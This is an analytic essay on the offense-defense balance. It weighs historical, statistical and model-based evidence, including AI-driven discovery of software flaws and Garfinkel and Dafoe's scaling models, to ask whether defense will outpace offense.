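# What evidence should be required before believing that defense will outpace offense

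## What it means to say that defense will outpace offense

The offense-defense balance is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it, for a stated attacker, defender and goal. Scholars of war developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why some periods are more dangerous than others. Writers on computer security, biological weapons and artificial intelligence have since borrowed it, mostly to make forecasts. The hopeful forecast, that defense will outpace offense, means that the harm attackers can do at a given cost will fall over time because defenses will improve and spread faster than attacks.

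A dispute from 2026 illustrates the claim. In April, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox web browser with fixes for 271 security flaws, which an early version of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found. The Firefox team took this as very good news in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. (A zero-day is a flaw that outsiders can use before the software's maker has a fix.) The team argued that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while the defender has to find them all. But the flaws in a program are finite, it said, and a machine that finds them cheaply lets the maker get rid of them.

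AI's ability to find software flaws led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organizations to prepare for a flood of urgent updates. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that AI in skilled hands makes it more likely that people will find and exploit flaws at scale, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. By September, some figures supported this concern. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Google had counted 18 flaws a month that attackers actually used so far in 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025.

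These people may not disagree. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, provided they can make the fixes and get them to users quickly. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) made both forecasts for Google Cloud, writing that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever but that a dangerous period will come first. "AI favors defense" could summarize either half of deSouza's view or the whole, so it isn't clear who disagrees with whom until the phrase specifies what is being compared.

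### Where the idea came from

The usual starting points for offense-defense theory are George Quester's *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977) and Robert Jervis's "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), which a Belfer Center volume treats as the theory's foundations. In a security dilemma, the weapons one country buys to feel safer make its neighbors less safe, so they buy weapons too, and everyone can end up worse off even though no one wanted a war. Jervis argued that the dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking and severe when attacking is easier.

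Jervis split "easier" into two questions. The first, which matters most for arms races, is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack it. The second, which matters most for crises, is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. Jervis also stressed that governments can get the answer badly wrong. European leaders before 1914 had watched Bismarck win wars quickly and with limited losses, and expected the next war to go the same way. When their armies attacked, they discovered that trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage.

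In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent 10 and the attacker must spend 30 to win, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio is better for the defender.

Glaser and Kaufmann define the ratio for a particular attacker and defender with their actual geography, so two rivals have two balances, one for each direction of attack. They assume that both sides choose the best strategy and forces available to them, so a general's blunder doesn't count as a change in the balance. They leave out each country's wealth and its soldiers' skill, which are separate reasons for winning. A defender with a ratio of 3 in its favor therefore still loses to an attacker who is willing to spend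 four times as much.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and computer security, uses nearly the same definition, the comparative investment each side needs for victory, and credits Glaser and Kaufmann with an early formal version. It also points out that the assumption of good strategy may not hold. An attacker who spends something will beat a company that spends nothing, whatever the investment ratio would be between two competent sides.

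### One pair of countries, two ratios

Suppose country A is thinking of conquering country B. B's army costs $10 billion, and A would need $30 billion worth of forces to beat it. The ratio of A's cost to B's is 3, which favors the defense.

The year, the border and the state of technology are the same as before, but A's goal has changed from taking B's land to blacking out B's cities by hitting power stations with missiles. B spends 10 billion dollars on interceptors, and A can get enough missiles past them for 4 billion. The ratio of A's spending to B's is 0.4, which favors the offense. We can't say whether "the balance" between A and B favors defense without specifying A's goal.

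These numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears in a real case. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) compared breaking into computer networks, which is fairly cheap, with the more expensive task of using computers to wreck machinery. The main example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant. To sabotage the centrifuges, the attackers had to know how the plant physically ran. They needed human spies to learn this, because such knowledge is mostly in engineers' heads. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear program back by less than three months.

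The attackers went ahead anyway. Slayton points out that both sides valued Iran's program at far more than either of them spent, so an unfavorable ratio did not stop an attacker who wanted the result badly enough. Unlike Glaser and Kaufmann, Slayton also counts how well an organization manages its systems among the factors that set the costs. On that view, much of what looks like an attacker's advantage in computing is really poor management by defenders, which an analyst would miss by assuming that both sides do their best.

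Such a ratio is hard to measure. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions earlier estimates of what an offensive computer operation costs, and they differ by a factor of a million. With errors that large, nobody could tell a ratio of 3 from a ratio of 0.4. Lohn also finds that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things, such as money, the extent of damage, the power to coerce, and even the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. That may be right for a survey of a whole field, but a forecaster should have to specify the attacker, the defender and the goal so that others can judge the forecast.

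Work on AI often takes a broader view. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) ask how the release of an AI system affects society as a whole, rather than a pair of rivals. This is reasonable because a system that anyone can download has no particular attacker or victim. But society as a whole has no single budget or strategy, so it is hard to say what the ratio's denominator would be. Corsi and colleagues also note that one AI system can favor offense in one area and defense in another.

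### Four claims that people run together

Even with the attacker, defender and goal all fixed, a person who is hopeful about defense might be claiming any of these:

1. Defense has the advantage now.
2. The advantage is growing.
3. Total harm will fall.
4. No catastrophe will occur.

"Defense will outpace offense" is a version of the claim that defense's advantage is growing, and it doesn't imply any of the other claims.

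Whether defense has the advantage now is a separate question from whether its position is improving. If the cost ratio, where values above 1 favor defense, falls from 3 this year to 2 next year, defense is still ahead but losing ground. If the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.5, defense is gaining but still behind. Lohn thinks the direction of change is more useful to study, because the aim is to push the balance further toward defense regardless of who is ahead today.

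A lead can also shrink because of the defender's own spending, at least on paper. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of AI in computer security, works with the ratio

R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d)

where q is the level of insecurity, a is the attacker's investment in AI and d is the defender's. The top is how much one more unit of attack raises insecurity, and the bottom is how much one more unit of defense lowers it. (So a low R is good for the defender, the reverse of the cost ratio above.) In the model, attackers profit in two ways. They can build stronger attacks, and they can learn to degrade the defenses already in place. The payoff from degrading defenses is zero when there are none and grows in proportion to d. Think of a mail filter: a trick for fooling it is worth little if ten people use the filter and a lot if everyone does. R can therefore start below 1 and climb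 as the defender invests more. That is a result about what can happen, and the model alone can't tell anyone how often it does.

Defense can outpace offense while total harm grows. Suppose attackers who spend $1 million do $10 million of damage, and better defenses then cut that damage to $6 million. Defense has outpaced offense, as defined. But if attackers now spend $2 million, because there is more to steal or there are more thieves, they do $12 million of damage and people are worse off than before.

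A shift toward defense reduces harm if the amount of attacking stays the same, but that amount is one of the things most likely to change. Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026* overlooks this when it says that "harms become less likely and less severe" as the balance shifts toward defense. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defense has a strong advantage, because attacks are hard and a few weapons are enough to deter them. As offensive advantage grows, their welfare falls and then rises, so they do worst somewhere in the middle. If the model is right, two states that start where offense has a strong advantage could do worse for a while as the balance moves toward defense.

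Total expected harm can also fall while the risk of catastrophe rises. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks a year and each does 1 million dollars of damage, for a total of 100 million. A new technology helps defenders cut this to 40 attacks, but it also creates a 1 percent chance each year of a single attack that does 5 billion dollars of damage. Expected harm falls to 90 million dollars a year (40 million plus 1 percent of 5 billion), but the chance of at least one such disaster over fifty years is about 40 percent. Total harm can also rise without a catastrophe, for example if petty fraud doubles every few years.

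In the Firefox dispute, Mozilla concedes that offense has had the advantage up to now but forecasts that this will change. The Google figures that Mascellino reported are a rough proxy for total harm over a few months, since they count a flaw that attackers use once the same as a flaw they use on a million machines. The forecast and the figures could both be correct. To disagree, they would have to cover the same quantity and date, such as losses from break-ins through Firefox in 2028.

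### Three kinds of argument

People argue for these claims, and for their opposites, in three main ways.

A trend argument expects conditions to stay stable or improve because they have done so in the past. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. Anyone who expects that share to hold next year is arguing from a trend.

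A general argument that defense will outpace offense relies on broad features of societies or markets, such as adaptation or greater resources, rather than on any particular defense. Lohn collected nine arguments for a defensive advantage in computer conflict and nine for an offensive one. One of the defensive arguments, for example, is that there are more defenders than attackers.

A mechanism-level case names an attack, a defense and each step by which the defense stops the attack. Mozilla comes close to making one for Firefox. In its account, an attacker needs an unrepaired flaw, the AI model finds the flaw first by reading the source code, engineers repair it, and the update reaches users before the attacker does.

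## The argument from history: the balance has rarely changed

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) concluded that predicting a new technology's dangers from its features would have worked badly in the past. Fears about new technologies usually start from this kind of reasoning. One example is the argument that if anyone can rent a machine that finds software flaws, attacks should get cheaper and the world more dangerous.

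Tabarrok's first example is computing, whose cost has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s. A calculation that once cost $10 million now costs about a dollar. Yet no country has gained a decisive advantage, and viruses and ransomware have never threatened a large share of the internet economy. Someone in the 1970s would probably have expected attackers to overrun every network if told that lone psychopaths would one day carry more computing power than IBM had ever produced. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok thinks is roughly what one would expect from economic growth and the spread of business onto the internet.

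In the longer record of war deaths, the share of the world's people killed each year varied a great deal from 1400 to 2013 but had almost no long-run trend. The rate was about the same in 1640, when armies had swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. In Tabarrok's reading, no later technology pushed the rate far outside its range from 1400 to 1650.

The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million, but Tabarrok sees no matching change in the number of biological attacks or the damage they do.

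Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance carries the burden of proof. AI might be different, or some threshold might lie ahead, but either claim "needs a lot of evidence". Tabarrok expects AI to change the world enormously, as the industrial revolution did, but not to suddenly make small groups able to destroy countries.

The argument is strongest as a criticism of the method of imagining an attack with a technology and inferring that attackers will win. Anyone using that method would have predicted disaster from cheap computing, modern weapons and cheap sequencing, so a pessimist who uses it again for AI should explain why it will work this time. Tabarrok also has some independent support. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analyzed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that their sizes and timing fit a process whose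 rules never changed. Clauset calls this "a profound mystery", given the huge changes in population, technology and ways of fighting over that period.

### Do these records measure the balance?

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objected that war deaths don't measure the balance. The balance is specific to an attacker, a defender and a goal, whereas the global death rate combines every war. It is also unclear whether a shift toward offense should raise or lower deaths. Offense-defense theory predicts more wars when attacking is easy but longer wars when defending is easy, and long wars can kill more people. The First World War, which favored the defense, had one of the highest death rates in six centuries.

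Deaths also depend on how much fighting people choose to do. If weapons become ten times as deadly per dollar and frightened governments fight a tenth as much, the death rate stays the same although the balance has moved. (Nuclear deterrence is one reason why governments might fight less.)

O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead, since some theorists expect the number of states in a region to fall when offense has the advantage. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 percent of the world's land. O'Keefe is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago held far less than 1 percent. That looks like a long run of successful offense, but states also grow by settlement and treaty, so territory isn't a reliable measure either. Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, listed shifts in the balance that don't seem to show up in the death rate. Castles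 favored defenders until cannon arrived, machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders again, and then tanks helped attackers.

Tabarrok could answer by dropping the word "balance" and relying on the death rate, which directly measures the mass death that most people fear. If cannon and tanks each shifted the balance but neither changed the death rate for long, perhaps the balance matters less than people assume. This is a good answer, but it changes the claim to one about total harm. O'Keefe also points out that a short period of advantage can be enough. Many peoples lost everything to a stronger neighbor, and they didn't recover it if the neighbor's advantage later faded.

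A different weakness of the computing and biology records is that they follow the price of only one input. Cheaper sequencing makes it cheaper to read a genome, but an attacker has to make a pathogen and spread it. If the price of sequencing was never what stopped attackers, a millionfold drop in that price wouldn't change much. Computers were likewise not enough for the makers of Stuxnet, who also needed spies. Tabarrok could fairly reply that pessimists should then name what does stop attackers today and show that AI removes it.

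### Valuables move to where people can defend them

Loss rates can stay level while the balance between offense and defense changes, because people put less online when they expect to lose more of it. Suppose businesses will tolerate losing about 1 percent a year of whatever they keep on the internet. With poor defenses they keep $1 billion there and lose $10 million, and with good defenses they keep $1 trillion there and lose $10 billion. In both cases attackers threaten only a small part of the internet economy, but the loss rate leaves out most of the cost of poor defenses, which is the business that people never do.

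Encryption is an example of such a shift. During the Second World War, teams of brilliant people managed to read messages from the German Enigma machine. Today anyone can download free encryption software that, as far as the public knows, no government can break. *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (Schneier, 2026) explains that the mathematics favors the defender because each bit added to a key slightly increases the defender's work but doubles the attacker's. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so going from 64 bits to 128 multiplies the number of keys an attacker must try by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, while at most roughly doubling the defender's work.

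Defense therefore gained enormously against attackers trying to read intercepted messages, and much of that gain came in the decades that Tabarrok describes as stable. The loss figures don't show this gain, because without strong encryption there would be much less commerce online, and the losses might look equally modest.

Schneier also gives most of the best reply. Attackers who can't break the encryption go around it, by stealing a password or using a bug in the surrounding software. Schneier thinks the advantage in computer security as a whole can pass from defender to attacker overnight and back again the next night. So Tabarrok can still say that a huge shift in one part of a contest needn't decide the whole. That is a weaker claim than that the balance rarely changes. Part of the stability also comes from people choosing what to expose, as when a company takes its files offline. People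 can't avoid an airborne pathogen in the same way, because they have to breathe.

### The flat line has hundredfold swings

The war chart looks flat partly because each step on its vertical axis multiplies the death rate by ten. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* reports that about 2 people in 100,000 died in armed conflict in both 1400 and 2000. In between, the rate reached about 150 in the Thirty Years' War, 90 in the First World War and 200 in the Second. In a world of eight billion people, a rise from 2 to 200 per 100,000 would increase deaths from 160,000 a year to 16 million.

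Tabarrok acknowledges the variation and can correctly say that a temporary swing isn't a trend. But people fear that a dangerous technology will cause such a swing, and a large enough one would kill everyone before the balance returned to normal.

O'Keefe thought the peaks were also getting higher, since the chart has no conflict above 100 deaths per 100,000 before 1600. But a reader of O'Keefe's post pointed out that the English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population and barely affected the world total, because few other countries were involved. Later wars involved much of the world at once, so global peaks could rise even if wars became no deadlier for the countries fighting them.

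The early data are also poor. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* warns that the underlying catalog is incomplete, especially for the distant past and outside Europe. Where the catalog has no estimate of deaths, Our World in Data enters 32, the minimum for inclusion. A war that killed 100,000 people could therefore appear in the chart as 32 deaths. In a later exchange with another reader, O'Keefe reported moving significantly away from the claim about rising peaks because of statistical arguments. Those arguments are based on an unusual feature of war deaths that makes any trend in them hard to find.

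### Heavy tails

A quantity is heavy-tailed when rare, enormous cases make up much of the total. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans kept their average height of 1.7 meters but their heights followed a power law, the heavy-tailed pattern that fits the sizes of large wars. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking down a line of these people would pass thousands of tiny ones before reaching a giant, and by then would have confidently formed an estimate of the average that was far too low.

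Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They estimated ξ, a measure of how heavy the tail of the distribution is, at about 1.5. If ξ is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite average, so the running average never settles as more wars are added. The true average must be finite, because a war can't kill more people than are alive, so they redid the calculation with the world's population as a ceiling. For large wars, scaled to today's population, the average came out roughly two to three times as high as the plain average of the recorded wars, because the record is too short to contain its fair share of the worst cases.

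Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the frequency of large wars over the past 500 years. Wars with more than 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied widely, so 60 years without one is weak evidence that such wars have become less likely.

They were criticizing the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued that violence has declined over the centuries. Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat replied that to conclude nothing changed after the Second World War, one must directly compare the periods before and after it. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) then searched for dates when the pattern of deaths changed, using methods they had tested on heavy-tailed data. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994.

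Clauset's results suggest otherwise. In simulated histories with unchanging rules, 62 percent had a stretch at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The postwar pattern would have to last about another century before a standard test could distinguish it from chance. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found that the gaps between conflicts are heavy-tailed, which makes a long quiet period even less surprising.

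This dispute partly supports Tabarrok's argument, because Clauset thinks that any change in the rules after 1945 can't have been dramatic, although he can't rule one out. But a process with stable rules can still be very dangerous. In Clauset's model, any given century has a 43 percent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

"No trend" is also a weak finding when the data are this noisy. Clauset finds no clear change in total deaths, and Tabarrok finds none in deaths per person. The world's population grew about sixfold over Clauset's period, so they can't both be exactly right about the same wars, though their data differ, since Clauset's leave out civil wars and civilian deaths. If a record is noisy enough to fit both descriptions, nobody can use it to tell a constant danger from one that has changed severalfold.

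### Survivors and the record they see

If humans had gone extinct, nobody would have been left to draw Tabarrok's chart. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who estimate risks from past frequencies therefore underestimate how likely catastrophes that kill all observers are. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) makes the same point with a toy model of a single catastrophe.

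Suppose, for example, that 1,000 planets each face a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that life survives one time in ten. Nothing happens on 500 planets, and life survives the catastrophe on 50 of the others. Historians would find a catastrophe in the records of only 9 percent of the 550 planets that still have life, although the true risk was 50 percent.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this creates a bias of the kind that earlier writers described. Readers worked through the reasoning under a forum post of the same name, Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). In one of their examples, you start out thinking that the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. After you survive a year, the probability that it is 1/2 falls to

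(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36.

You would get the same answer if the event were rain and you had seen one dry day. On this view, the mistake is treating the past frequency as the risk. Someone who has never seen rain makes the same mistake by putting the chance of rain at zero. Some readers found that a small bias remains under some assumptions about which observers to count, but the main reply seems right. Survival is evidence that the risk is low, and it deserves as much weight as any other run of uneventful years.

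### Fifty quiet years

That weight is smaller than people tend to expect. Take an event that has never happened, such as a biological attack that kills a million people, and suppose it has the same chance p of happening each year. The probability of fifty years without one is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest value of p that still gives such a run a 5 percent chance comes from

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.058.

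Under the statisticians' "rule of three," if an event hasn't happened in n trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. For fifty years without such an attack, the limit is about 6 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next fifty years would be about 95 percent. So at the usual standard of confidence, fifty years without an attack don't rule out that one is very likely in the next fifty.

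The limit is higher still if the technology became cheap only recently, because the earlier years are little evidence of what happens when many people can afford it. With ten relevant years, the limit is 26 percent a year. (The shortcut gives 30 percent because it overestimates the limit when n is small.) Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take about 300 years without an attack, under unchanged conditions.

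A defender of Tabarrok could fairly object that an upper limit isn't a best guess. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating chances from a short record, gives 1/52, or about 2 percent, for the coming year. But its assumptions also imply roughly even odds of at least one attack in the next fifty years. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower may well be right, but needs reasons from outside the record, such as how hard it is to make and spread a pathogen.

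Counting years can also exaggerate how much testing has taken place. Replying to Tabarrok, the writer Gwern pointed out that bombs far larger than any in existence appear feasible, and that perhaps fewer than ten governments have ever been able to consider building them. Billions of other people never had the chance, so the fact that they didn't build one isn't evidence.

### What a trend can establish

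A trend is good evidence about common events under steady conditions. VulnCheck, for example, counted 14 exploited flaws out of 1,061. If those flaws are typical, the true share is probably between 0.7 and 2.2 percent, and it would be reasonable to expect a similar share next month. That expectation would be less reasonable for next year if a new model could turn any published flaw into a working attack for a dollar.

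How far a trend carries forward depends on what caused it. Tabarrok suggests, tentatively, that the balance matters little because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the territory it takes, and a hacker needs good security, so a technology that makes attacking easier hurts them as well. (Tabarrok's later *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* adds that defenders adjust their investments to new threats.) Wei Dai replied that the suggestion doesn't fit a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered germ, because that person isn't defending anything. David Manheim argued that if attackers' need to defend themselves explains past stability, that is a reason to worry more about AI and biology.

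Another reply is that a threshold could arise from the time software makers take to repair flaws. If they always take a few days, the delay does little harm while attackers need weeks to use a flaw, but a great deal once attackers need only minutes. Loss figures from the years when attackers were slow would not show that this change was coming.

Tabarrok's history establishes that "this technology makes attacks easier, so attackers will win" is a poor forecasting rule, and pessimists should take that seriously. But the hopeful forecast requires a fall in the harm attackers can do at a given cost, and even on a generous reading, Tabarrok's records show only that this harm has stayed level.

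## General arguments: defenders adapt and have more resources

A record in which neither offense nor defense has gained ground gives no reason to expect a safer future, so people who think defense will pull ahead usually offer a further argument. Some point out that people respond to threats. Others point out that people who want to be safe have far more money and talent than people who want to hurt them. Neither argument depends on a particular defense, so anyone who accepts them can be hopeful even about dangers no one has studied yet.

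### The cheapest countermeasure

Tabarrok's theory of equilibrium starts from the failed predictions about "peak oil". In the early 2000s, many books and documentaries warned that civilization would collapse as oil ran short. Oil prices reached a record in 2008, and American consumption peaked at about the same time, but civilization did not collapse. Tabarrok argues that the forecasters assumed prices would keep rising and nobody would react.

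Suppose oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel. A plastics maker who can replace each barrel with $150 worth of vegetable oil will pay $150. Buyers with cheaper substitutes will pay even less, so $200 is the most anyone has to pay, and many won't pay that much.

Tabarrok applies the same reasoning to attacks. In the nineteenth century, an assassin had to get close to a president because guns were inaccurate at long range. Then cheap rifles let assassins shoot from half a kilometer away. The Secret Service responded by buying an armored limousine and putting presidents behind bulletproof glass, so a forecast based only on the rifles would have predicted far too many deaths. Tabarrok expects small assassin drones to lead to spending on counter-drones rather than many more assassinations of leaders.

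The general rule is that a new attack costs the defender at most

min(L, c)

where L is the loss if the defender does nothing and c is the cost of the cheapest countermeasure that works. Tabarrok imagines $10,000 worth of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. If a navy can protect the carrier for $50 million (an invented figure), the drones cost it half a percent of what a naive forecaster would expect. The more valuable the target, the more countermeasures are worth buying, so Tabarrok thinks that shifts in the balance partly correct themselves.

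This is a strong argument against forecasts that leave out the defender's reaction, and it could explain why so many historical records look flat. But it predicts only stability, which isn't enough to support the hopeful forecast that defense will outpace offense. The navy in the example has spent $50 million to be about as safe as it was before the drones existed.

Attackers can also switch to substitutes, whereas an oil field doesn't adapt when people switch to vegetable oil. If the navy blocks every $10,000 drone attack, it raises the attacker's cost only to that of the next-cheapest method, which might be a $15,000 underwater drone. The navy then needs another countermeasure. Substitution therefore limits the attacker's costs as well as the defender's, and attacker adaptation can cancel much of the protection the defender paid for.

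Even successful adaptation can be expensive. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, partly because they spend heavily on arms to deter attacks. Two countries that kept the peace this way would look stable in a chart of war deaths, even though both had become much poorer.

### Richer defenders and open societies

Defenders' greater resources are a reason to expect defense to improve. A criminal gang can rent the newest machines, but the banks, software companies and governments it attacks can rent many more. They can also hire openly, share what they learn and call the police, while the gang has to hide. If a technology is useful to everyone, the side with more people and money should get more out of it. People who hope that good AI will stop bad AI often rely on this reasoning.

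The physicist David Deutsch gives a more ambitious version in *The Beginning of Infinity*. His "principle of optimism" is that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, so people can prevent any harm that the laws of physics allow them to prevent, once they know how and have the time and resources. In an interview with Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he used the principle to argue that world peace is possible, because only the laws of physics can permanently limit the creation of knowledge.

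On this view, open societies create knowledge faster than their enemies because they let people criticize leaders and ideas, which helps them find mistakes. Deutsch contrasts ancient Athens, which debated its policies and welcomed foreigners, with Sparta, which put almost all its effort into staying the same and so was unlikely to find many improvements. By the same reasoning, a dictatorship or terrorist group that punishes doubt should fall further behind its targets every year.

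Deutsch also has an explanation for why dangers look worse in advance. In 1798 Thomas Malthus predicted that population would outgrow the food supply. He was roughly right about population, but food production grew even faster. Population was easier to forecast because it depended less on ideas that nobody had thought of yet. People today may be making the same mistake when they can describe an attack in detail but not the defense that someone will invent against it.

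This is a good reason not to treat the lack of a known defense as proof that none will exist. But nobody can describe future attacks either. If Deutsch is right that no one can predict the content of future knowledge, then no one can predict from the growth of knowledge alone that defensive discoveries will come first.

Much of Deutsch's evidence also comes from dangers with no opponent to adapt to people's defenses. People learned to farm better and to boil their drinking water, and they now have some idea of how to deflect an asteroid. Athens did face an opponent, and Sparta decisively defeated it in 404 BCE. As Deutsch could reply, modern science does make today's open societies far stronger than Athens was. But Deutsch also suspects that many earlier periods of open inquiry ended in tragedy and that ours is the only one to have lasted, so by Deutsch's own account, open societies have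 not reliably survived.

Attackers can copy knowledge as well as create it. Deutsch notes that the Athenian leader Pericles knew his city's openness let in enemy spies. Someone who downloads a published method doesn't need a tradition of criticism to use it. Open societies may create knowledge much faster than their enemies and still not keep much of a lead in the knowledge that attackers need.

### What happens when both sides grow

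Suppose defenders have 100 times as much money as attackers, and a new technology doubles what every dollar buys. Defenders gain 100 times as much as attackers, but the ratio between them is still 100 to 1, so it isn't obvious that anyone is safer.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens to a contest when both sides invest more. They describe each contest by a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments:

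E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is a measure of success, such as the amount of territory captured. Some earlier definitions of the balance assumed that S depends only on the ratio of A to D. Under that assumption, if $3 million of offense is just enough to beat $1 million of defense, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million.

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that many contests don't work like this. A wall along half a border is a poor defense, because the attacker can go around it. A wall along the whole border may be very hard to get past, so doubling the spending can much more than double the protection. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the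 resources.

Their model of an invasion shows how this can happen. An attacker can strike at any of ten places along a border. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. To break through at a place, the attacker needs more than twice as many troops as the defender has there. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight in any one place.

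Even when the two sides have equal resources, the amount that gets through depends on how much each has. With 1 unit each, the attacker sends its whole unit against a tenth of a unit of defense, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With 2 or 3 units each, 1.2 gets through, and with 4 units each, 0.8 does. With 5 units each, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the most the attacker can send against any one point, which is one unit.

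Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. If a program has N flaws, the expected number that attackers find and defenders miss is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The first part of the formula is the number of flaws that attackers find, and the rest is the share that defenders miss. When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so more searching by both gives attackers more to use. When defenders have found nearly all of them, attackers have almost nothing left to find alone. So growing investment favors offense at low levels and defense at high levels.

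The model partly settles an older dispute about whether searching for flaws helps defenders. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that it helps little because attackers rarely find the same flaws. In the model, his argument holds when both sides have found few flaws but fails when defenders have found most of them.

The result depends on a model in which each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, no one adds new flaws during the search, and the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort until none are left. The model also treats a flaw as closed as soon as a defender finds it, and everything happens in a single round, so neither side can respond to what the other does. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern still holds if the two sides' discoveries overlap or if extra effort brings diminishing returns. They suspect it also holds over several rounds,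 but they hadn't studied this in depth.

For the later advantage to defense to appear, defenders must be able to cover every route that an attacker could take, and full coverage of a route must actually stop the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could manage this against missiles. They use a model in which the number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. Suppose P is one half, Q is 1 and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. A quarter of the missiles get through, which means 5 hits from 20 missiles and 50 hits from 200. To escape this pattern, the ship would have to fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better,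 since they can hover in place and coordinate closely, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider that far from certain.

The same technology could therefore help defenders in one contest and attackers in another, even if everyone's budget grew at the same rate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, a shorter article from the same year, Garfinkel and Dafoe stress how often forecasts of the balance have failed. They think the effect of having more of an existing capability is easier to predict than the effect of a new kind of weapon, because people have to discover new tactics by trial and error. Even so, they worry that tools for finding flaws could help attackers most at first.

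### An illustration with 100 flaws

A simplified version of the software model, with illustrative numbers, shows how much can depend on whether defenders fix every flaw they find. A program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share x of them. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use 100x(1 − x) flaws on average. If defenders fix only 60 percent of what they find, attackers can use 100x(1 − 0.6x).

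| Share that each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 83% | 14 | 42 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, attackers have the most usable flaws when each side finds half of them, and almost none once each side finds 99 percent. This is the hopeful case, in which safety follows a dangerous period. If defenders repair only 60 percent of the flaws they find, the danger doesn't pass. Once each side finds 99 percent, attackers have about 40 usable flaws, more than four times as many as when both sides were bad at searching.

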